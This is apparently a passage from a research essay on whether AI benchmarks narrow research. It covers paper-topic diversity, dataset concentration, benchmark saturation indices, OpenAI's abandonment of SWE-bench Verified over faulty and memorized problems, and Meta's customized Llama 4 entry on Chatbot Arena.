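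Donoho also gives an example that counts against his own optimism. While he was working with a biologist on gene-activity data, a software package called Seurat spread through the field so fast that, within a few meetings, the biologist went from asking whether to trust it to saying they had no choice but to use it. After studying some of the many competing tools, Donoho concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to pick up. Seurat was a tool, not a contest entry, but its spread suggests that easy sharing can lead a field to settle on one method for reasons other than quality.

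Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, acknowledges the critics' complaint that fixed tests encourage narrow research. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the complaint as true and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. AI researchers had put the test questions online and used them thousands of times, when statisticians would have kept them secret. He answers that a benchmark's ranking of models usually holds in other settings, even when the scores don't.

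*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports how existing models did on newly collected images. In one comparison, which counted a model as correct if the right label was among its first five guesses, all 13 leading models scored between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points lower on the new images, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a harder test, using a dataset they built from noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements.

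These results are good evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced real improvement and not just test-specific gains. They are weaker evidence against a competency trap, because both comparisons included only deep neural networks, which all benefited from the same accumulated practice. A trap would show up in a comparison between deep learning and a method that few people had worked on. ImageNot was also the same size as ImageNet, so it could not show whether some other method would do better with a tenth of the data.

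Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as reliable as rankings of image models, partly because some developers prepare more than others for a given test. Many language model rankings also combine several tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. A lab that drops a method because it fell two places on a combined leaderboard has less justification than an image researcher who dropped one because of its benchmark ranking in 2015.

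### What history leaves out

As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, every idea they present as undervalued eventually succeeded, which is why anyone remembers it. A fair way to estimate the exaptation tax would be to list all the methods that were unfashionable in, say, 2003 and count how many deserved more work. The list would include neural networks, along with many methods that scored just as low and never succeeded. Without the failures, it is impossible to tell whether researchers in 2003 were making a mistake or a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

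The choice of designs also biases the comparison in favor of benchmarks. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the designs that had become important during the ImageNet period, generally by doing well on ImageNet. A design that scored badly on ImageNet in 2014 but would have done well on ImageNot had little chance of being included. The stable ranking of the designs they retrained therefore doesn't rule out good designs among those that did poorly on ImageNet.

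Interviews have a similar weakness. People who stayed in AI and became prominent are easy to interview about why their methods won, but someone who left in 2005 because a grant application failed is much harder to find. Memories also change once the outcome is known. A researcher who worked on support vector machines in 2003 may now remember having more doubts about the method than they did at the time.

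Benchmark contests can record the scores of losing entries, a kind of evidence that the earlier period lacks. Historians could test these entries the way Denrell's results suggest testing a lab's dropped methods, by having researchers develop a random sample of them further with only the computing power available at the time. The partial lotteries that Lotfi and colleagues propose would give better evidence. If a conference chose at random among papers of similar merit, researchers could follow the accepted and rejected ideas for ten years and measure how much rejection hindered an idea's development.

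## Counts of papers and model releases: has AI research narrowed, and do labs share the same tests?

A database of papers includes work that nobody cited, which most histories and interviews leave out, so counting papers gives a better idea of how widely a field has searched. The counts suggest that AI research stopped broadening in the 2010s. Counts of the benchmarks in model announcements are harder to interpret, because labs advertise results on a wide variety of tests, but models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

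### Topics in AI papers up to 2020

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) measured the range of AI research on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI, using the site's subject labels and the vocabulary typical of AI papers. They then used a program to find groups of words that often appear in the same abstracts, and treated each group as a topic. After discarding groups that were too general or too short to interpret, they had more than 550 topics, including medical scans, recommendation systems and a statistical technique called Gaussian processes.

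They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly papers spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares,

H = Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i and a lower total means more diversity. Ten equal topics give 0.1, while a field with 91% of its papers on one topic and 1% on each of nine others gives 0.83. The Rao-Stirling measure also considers how different the topics are:

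D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is larger when topics i and j seldom appear in the same paper. On this measure, a field split between image recognition and theorem proving would normally be more diverse than one split between image and video recognition. Weitzman's measure adds up distances between topics but ignores how many papers each one has, so a topic with a handful of papers can count as much as one with thousands.

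The first two measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another topic model, a different way of selecting AI papers, and samples of 1,000 papers from each year since 2010. The results were broadly the same, although diversity fell at the end in some versions.

This is better evidence that the field stopped broadening than that it narrowed. It also concerns topics, whereas a competency trap concerns methods. Topic diversity rose while researchers were first trying deep learning on many new problems, and Koch and Peterson's counts show deep learning's lead over other methods growing in the same years. A measure of topics could easily miss this growing reliance on one method.

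As with patents, shares can hide growth. About 60% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018, so a topic that only kept its share still gained many papers. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field. They add that some diversity may be of little use, for instance if academics keep using older techniques because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones.

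### Company research

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one author from a company with the rest, drawing repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs, and universities about health care, law and ethics. Companies also specialized in adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, so they did not neglect hazards in general.

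The contrast is less clear between individual organizations. For 188 organizations with many AI papers from 2018 to 2020, Klinger and colleagues estimated in 18 ways how being a company affected the breadth of an organization's research, adjusting for its number of papers. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of the estimates, but only five of those were more than twice their margin of statistical error. Leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organizations, as were Google and Microsoft. These universities also worked with companies more than most others did. They may have followed the companies' interests, or both may have pursued the research they expected to give the best results.

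Papers involving companies received an average of 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the others, but the median was only one for company papers and zero for the rest. Companies' preference for popular topics explains only a little of the gap. After adjusting for topic, year and the number of participants, company papers still received an estimated 2.1 times as many citations, or about that. Klinger and colleagues think this influence could pull other researchers toward the companies' narrower interests, but they did not test whether people who cite or work with companies later change what they study.

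None of this involves benchmarks directly. A company might publish on a narrow range of topics because it competes on benchmarks, or because it sells advertising and wants better recommendation systems.

### Counts since 2020

The papers in that study predate today's chatbots. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted journal and conference papers into 150 topics and found that inequality between topics fell until around 2012 and then rose. It tentatively attributes the rise to deep learning overshadowing other subjects.

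In both studies the field stopped broadening, but the dates differ by about five years. One possible reason is that some of the increase in diversity that Klinger and colleagues measured came from new groups starting to use arXiv, since about 94% of the AI papers in their collection date from after 2012. They sampled the same number of papers from each year, which corrects for the small number of early papers but not for changes in who wrote them.

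Counts of particular topics show a larger recent change. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 5 papers on large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Across all the conferences it followed, large language models overtook reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) during 2024 to become the most common topic, and reached about 1,296 papers in 2025. Large language models were among the ten most common topics overall even at CVPR, a computer vision conference that had no papers on them before 2020.

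This near-ninetyfold rise depends partly on the counting method. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) divided the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. The ratio was 2.39 for large language models and 2.67 for self-supervised speech processing. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision. The studies cover different periods and conferences, and they also define topics differently. Researchers were already working on closely related systems before 2022, often under names such as "pretrained language models", and a count that looks for a newer phrase would miss many of those papers.

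*How Does Research Evolve?* also found that the five topics declining most were all in machine learning: classical inference, fairness theory, offline reinforcement learning, the training of deep networks, and learning from graphs. Classical machine learning topics lost papers in absolute terms, whereas Koch and Peterson reported that counts for older methods held steady up to 2018. Several of the five topics involve deep learning, so the declines were not limited to methods that compete with it.

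In measures of similarity, a change of style can also look like a change of subject. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the wording of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. It describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI, while diversity in physics and mathematics stayed flat. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to grow much more alike after 2022, but much of that increase disappeared when the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. Studies of AI papers need the same check, especially now that many researchers draft papers with the same few chatbots.

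Even an accurate count of papers on large language models would be a poor measure of variety within that topic. Two such papers might cover quite different ways of training models, or the same model applied to different problems. Anyone looking for a competency trap would first have to classify the papers by method.

### Datasets that everyone uses

Research can also narrow if everyone aims at the same targets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020, drawing on Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets in them. They divided the papers into 133 communities, each working on one task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. If a community has n datasets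 and researchers use dataset i in xᵢ papers, the coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2(n − 1) Σᵢ xᵢ).

The numerator compares every pair of datasets. G is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they use only one. For example, four datasets with 24, 10, 4 and 2 uses give a G of 0.60, which was the median across communities in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of the communities, Koch and colleagues estimated a rise in G of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration grew more slowly in language tasks, and not every version of the analysis showed growth there.

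The Gini can rise even when a community uses more datasets. Suppose researchers add two datasets to the four in the example and use each new one once. The Gini rises from 0.60 to 0.69, although the old datasets are used as much as before. This effect may have contributed to the trend, because Koch and colleagues found that communities created many datasets that few people later used. However, they report that the trend largely held when they replaced the Gini with other measures.

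In the median community, researchers also used datasets made for other tasks nearly 58% of the time. Only about 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their systems on a dataset built for that task. Across the whole website, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Bernard Koch gave one reason in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview about the study. A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one because reviewers will recognize it. This resembles the railways' choice of gauge more than a competency trap, because the researcher would switch if everyone else did.

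Sharing a dataset has benefits too. Koch and colleagues say that a community needs some concentration to establish whether a benchmark is any good, and that only a few institutions can afford to build very large datasets or have access to the necessary data. Researchers who share a dataset can still use different methods, as they did in the ImageNet contest, where deep learning displaced its rivals. Koch told AIhub that the study gauged risks and did not show that research had been distorted.

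### The tests that labs announce

Developers now introduce large models mainly through company announcements, so Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks in those announcements. They covered 139 model releases in 2025 by 11 developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China. Of these releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 benchmarks.

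These figures can be used to test for evaluation monoculture, which means that labs rely either on the same few tests or on many tests that reward the same thing. Labs do not appear to rely on the same few tests, since 63.2% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Only about 9% were used by five or more developers.

However, counting benchmarks gives a test that one lab mentioned once the same weight as a widely reported one. Labs share a small core of tests and also report many that few others use. The most common test, the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, appeared in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

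The most widely used benchmarks favour mathematics and science. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by how many developers and releases used them, and classed ten of the top fifteen as tests of mathematics. That count is slightly too high because it includes GPQA Diamond, which tests chemistry, physics and biology. Three of the other five test programming. In the most popular tests of general knowledge, about 30% of the questions were on science, including mathematics, and 19% were on the humanities and social sciences. None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias or safety.

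Western and Chinese developers favoured somewhat different benchmarks. GPQA Diamond was the most popular among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was first in China and sixth in the West. MMMU, which combines images and text, was second in the West and thirtieth in China.

Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and more than half of those 36 dated from 2025. A lab that writes its own test can choose a problem that rivals have ignored, which could encourage exploration, or one that its existing method already handles well.

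Developers seem willing to use tests with reported flaws. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in the popular benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark came after that report. As with famous datasets, developers may value a test because buyers and journalists know it.

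Labs' tests probably differ less than the announcements suggest. Baack and colleagues say that the benchmarks in them are unlikely to match a lab's full internal tests. A developer that runs 100 tests can publish the dozen on which it does best, so two labs with identical internal tests could publish quite different lists. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the releases that mentioned it. In others, they called it a test of reasoning or of working as an agent.

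Baack and colleagues chose developers partly by their performance on a leaderboard, so a small lab with an unusual method would probably not appear in their sample. They also collected data for only one year, so they cannot tell whether the shared core is growing or shrinking.

### One ability behind many tests

Labs could use different tests and still form a monoculture of the second kind. For example, eleven labs could each publish results on a different set of algebra problems while all working toward the same skill.

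Factor analysis, a technique from intelligence testing, can check for this. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it treats models as people sitting an exam and benchmarks as the questions. It then separates the differences in scores that many benchmarks share from those specific to one. If a single factor explains most of the variance (the spread in scores), a model's scores on a few tests roughly predict its scores on the rest.

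*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variance. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. In human intelligence tests, a single component typically explains 40% to 60%.

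Some of that 90% comes from comparing old models with new ones. If a sample includes models from 2023 and 2025, the later ones will be better at almost everything, so scores on different tests will look closely related. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the first component still explained 77%.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
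| Krakauer, all differences | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024), as cited by Krakauer | 591 | 12 | 66% |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the first component explained about half of the variance in the data behind its own index of model capabilities. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on any two. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79). If all k tests in a set had the same correlation r with one another, the first component would explain

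(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. For 17 tests and a correlation of 0.73, that is about 75%, which is close to several of the figures in the table. The lower figure from Epoch AI's index shows how much the answer depends on which models and tests go into the analysis.

The techniques also differ. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), principal components absorb some of the error in individual tests, while factor analysis keeps that error separate. *ADELE technical blog* notes that of two studies from 2023, one found three factors and the other found only one. Epoch AI also warns, in *benchmark scores are well correlated*, that data covering long periods produce higher correlations, including between tests on which current models differ.

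Krakauer calculated how many independent tests the five benchmarks amounted to. The answer would have been 5 if the benchmarks were completely unrelated and 1 if they all ranked and spaced the models identically. It was about 1.2 for the raw scores and 1.6 after removing the trend over time. By this measure, a sixth benchmark of the same sort in a lab's announcement would give readers little new information about its model.

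Krakauer's suggestion that the common factor has weakened is less certain. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onward. But the later group contained only four models, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change the result a great deal. Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

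The figures still support a monoculture of the second kind among the popular benchmarks, which has two possible explanations. The benchmarks may be too alike, since most pose problems in mathematics, science or programming that have a definite answer, or the models themselves may be. If every lab trains similar networks on similar data, a model with more computing power will be better at nearly everything, so the same model will score best even on very different tests. Krakauer adds a third influence, labs' efforts to improve their scores on all the well-known benchmarks at once.

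Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models tests of unrelated skills that no lab has prepared for. If the correlations stayed high, the cause would lie in the models, and replacing the benchmarks would not make the field more varied. If the correlations fell sharply, the choice of benchmarks would be hiding differences between labs.

If a common factor means that most benchmarks measure the same ability, a challenger method that was better at that ability would show its advantage on nearly every test, and labs would notice it quickly. A method with other strengths, such as being easy to explain or needing little data, would do poorly on most of the tests, so its developers would find few that suited it even among 231 benchmarks.

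### New tests and new methods

Labs change their tests quickly, which makes them less obvious candidates for a competency trap than a lab that practised on one fixed test for ten years. Of the benchmarks that developers announced in 2025, 71.9% were at most three years old, and 28.1% were released that year. Developers replace benchmarks partly because models soon reach the top of the scale.

A lab can switch benchmarks without exploring, because some benchmarks test the same skill. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME count as two benchmarks, although they are the same contest in successive years. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of it, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU. All three are in the top fifteen.

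The move toward tests of agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, is a larger change. Baack and colleagues found 12 benchmarks of strategic planning, all published in 2025, and 13 of combining software tools, 12 of them from 2024 or 2025. Over the same two years, new mathematics benchmarks fell from 14 to 8 and new programming benchmarks from 9 to 7. Labs were therefore working on questions they had rarely tested before, which fits half of March's definition of exploration. The counts do not show whether labs tried new methods to answer those questions. A lab could train its usual model on examples of tool use much as it had trained it on mathematics problems.

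Replacing benchmarks frequently should weaken a competency trap somewhat, because the incumbent method loses the advantage of practice with a particular test's quirks when that test goes out of use. But the incumbent's tuned settings, training recipes and infrastructure carry over to the next test, so a challenger will still be behind.

Labs made at least one real change of method during this period. From September 2024, developers released models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Two of the first, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, had the highest general scores of the 19 models that Krakauer compared. Competition on benchmarks did not stop labs from developing these models, which immediately did well on existing benchmarks. But as with AlexNet, a quick success does not show how often labs drop methods that take longer to succeed.

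### Whether benchmarks caused the narrowing

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks narrow the paths open to research, because labs with the best scores gain prestige, citations and public trust, and others then design systems to compete with them. They support this argument with concepts and examples, not counts. Counts in other studies are compatible with it, but graphics cards, company investment and deep learning's better results could also have narrowed research, even without published rankings.

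Research on language gives some reason to doubt that concentration on a few datasets was the main cause of the narrowing. Between 2015 and 2020, concentration grew more slowly in language tasks than in the field as a whole. Language researchers also built more of their own datasets. In the median language community, they borrowed datasets only 27.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% in computer vision. If a few dominant datasets pushed a community toward a single approach, language research should have stayed varied for longer. Instead, large language models came to dominate its leading conference within three years. The comparison is rough, because the dataset counts end in 2020 and language researchers may have converged on a few tests after that.

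Face recognition may offer a better test, because one of its most popular datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn by its creators after a controversy over privacy. The withdrawal had nothing to do with which methods were in fashion, so researchers could measure how the variety of methods in face recognition papers changed afterwards and compare that with the change in similar fields that kept their main dataset. A larger increase in face recognition would suggest that the dataset had been holding other methods back. The comparison could miss this effect if researchers had moved to another dataset that favored the same methods.

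## Measurements of the benchmarks: saturation and gains that do not carry over

Models may reach the top of a benchmark's scale because they have mastered the task, because the test is too coarse to separate good models from slightly better ones, or because labs have tuned their models to the test. Only some of these explanations fit a competency trap.

If models have mastered a task, a lab has no reason to look for a better way to do it. A coarse test is more worrying because it hides small differences. On a test of 400 questions, two models that score around 92% have to differ by nearly four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A new method two points better than the current one would look much the same, so a lab would see no reason to switch. Judging by the practice model, labs would be most likely to miss modest improvements of this kind.

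Tuning a model to a test can help sustain a competency trap by raising the score a challenger has to beat, though it is not a trap in itself. In the earlier example, a challenger with a potential of 100 needed 33 trials to pass an incumbent that scored 80. If the incumbent's developers add five points by tuning it to the test's quirks, the challenger needs 38 trials, unless someone tunes it the same way.

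New questions can help show why scores on a benchmark have saturated. If models have mastered the task, their scores should hold up on new questions of the same kind. If labs tuned their models to the old questions, the scores should fall. If the test was too coarse, a larger or harder one should separate models that had scored about the same. The same checks apply to safety tests, where mistaking tuning for mastery could do more harm.

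### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that any model has reached. To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions. Some of the gap between them may come from the luck of which questions the test contains, so they estimate its standard error:

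SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m ),

where m is the effective number of questions. They divide the gap by this standard error,

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

and turn the result into an index:

S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its uncertainty.

The textbook choice for m is the actual number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise seldom count as saturated. This choice can greatly change the index. For example, if the best model scores 92% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, setting m = 20 gives a standard error of about 0.090, an R of 0.22 and an index of 0.95. With m = 400, the standard error is about 0.020, R is 0.99 and the index is 0.38.

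| Best score | Fifth-best score | Questions | Effective number of questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 400 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 92% | 90% | 400 | 400 | 0.38 |
| 92% | 90% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 32% | 30% | 400 | 20 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the top models get more than two-thirds of the questions wrong, but the index is higher than in the first row. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from saturation in their definition. The index can't separate the two because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

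Stagnant benchmarks are the better place to look for a competency trap. If every lab relied on the same method and had already achieved most of the gains it could offer, their models would probably cluster at a similar score well below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues note that a stagnant benchmark may separate models again after methods change, such as when models start to reason in steps or use tools. Such a cluster could also mean that the task is hard for every known method, or that many of the test's answers are wrong.

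The formula also treats two models' errors as independent, but models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the gap between their scores more reliable than the formula implies. The index therefore probably overstates saturation where all the models answered the same questions.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They took benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from widely cited papers, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more.

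The figure of 29 depends on the default settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band on their five-band saturation scale. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

The threshold of 0.7 is also strict in one respect, because it requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they call two scores different, and at 1.96 the index is only about 0.02. Many benchmarks outside the group of 29 therefore could not clearly separate their top five models either.

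When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation best. The effect of age was small. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend in age alone was not statistically significant. Part of the effect of size comes from the index's formula, which gives a test with more questions a lower index even if the scores are the same, as the table shows.

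Akhtar and colleagues suggest that labs' repeated efforts to do well on a fixed test gradually bring the top scores closer together, but they say their analysis doesn't identify the cause. Older tests would tend to saturate even if nobody prepared for them, because they were written for weaker models. If preparation were the main cause, popular tests should saturate faster than obscure ones of the same age. After adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and either a benchmark's citations or how often it appeared in developers' reports.

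They also found that benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help, because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. Secrecy also only prevents a lab from training a model on the questions themselves, so the lab can still train it on the same type of task.

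Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, which may be the most useful finding for benchmark designers.

The sample includes only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards. It probably omits tests that labs abandoned soon after saturation, so the study may understate how often benchmarks saturate.

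### Two fast rises

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems published by Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved before, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

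The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven, which left 43. The revision accounts for little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to solve in 2025, a score of 5% on the original 50 would be only about 8% on the 31 sound ones.

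There is good evidence that the improvement carried over to mathematics outside the test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists several open problems that AI systems resolved in 2026, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Labs couldn't have trained on the answers, because none were known. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave five models 68 unsolved problems of the kind posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Models had mastered Tier 4 by then, but a harder test could still show differences between them.

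The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring ordinary work by having AI agents carry out real freelance projects. The score is the share of results that reviewers judge at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The index is far from saturated, since one leading model scores about twice as high as another.

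GPT-6 Astra's results also show how a saturated headline test can mislead readers about overall progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by reporting scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the organizers of ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% with their standard software and 99.9% with a different setup. Whether the puzzles are saturated therefore depends on the software that connects the model to them.

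Broader indices differ on how much GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both models 61 on the firm's general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. This uneven pattern could come from OpenAI's focus on mathematics, the choice of tests in each index, or a method that happens to suit mathematics. Only the last could be part of a competency trap.

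### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project, and the model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Model developers widely reported scores on the benchmark when they announced new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

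OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI chose 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

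Most of the faulty problems had tests that would reject a correct solution. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", although that name didn't appear in the problem description. In others, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. By this estimate, the slowdown happened at least partly because the test was reaching its practical limit, so it is not evidence that the labs' methods had stopped improving.

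OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number.

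Developers need not have intended this, because the problems come from public software that many of them use as training data. It still produces gains that are specific to the test. A challenger trained on less public code would have memorized fewer answers, so it could score lower than the incumbent even if it was just as good at programming.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development, though its evidence was narrower than this conclusion. It showed that all three models had seen some of the problems and reported that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark where it found fewer and milder cases of the same fault.

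### Llama 4 and private tests on Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site calculates each model's strength from these votes, so that the chance of model i beating model j is

P = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where π is a model's strength. It then converts the strengths to a points scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

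In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, appeared in second place on the Arena. Willison at first reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then noticed that Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one Meta had released.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized its entry to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes with the models' answers. According to The Decoder (2025), the entry gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that the released version ranked below rivals that were already months old when LMArena tested it.

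Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models, and one of its executives denied that the company had manipulated the results. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the Arena did not specifically forbid customized entries.

The customized version ranked higher than the released model. It may also have been more pleasant to talk to, since people preferred its answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta built both models in much the same way, so the episode is evidence of tuning to a leaderboard, not of a competency trap.

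Weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the Arena and published a score only for the one they chose. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of its members work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

Choosing the best of several uncertain scores makes a model look better than it is. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

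The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

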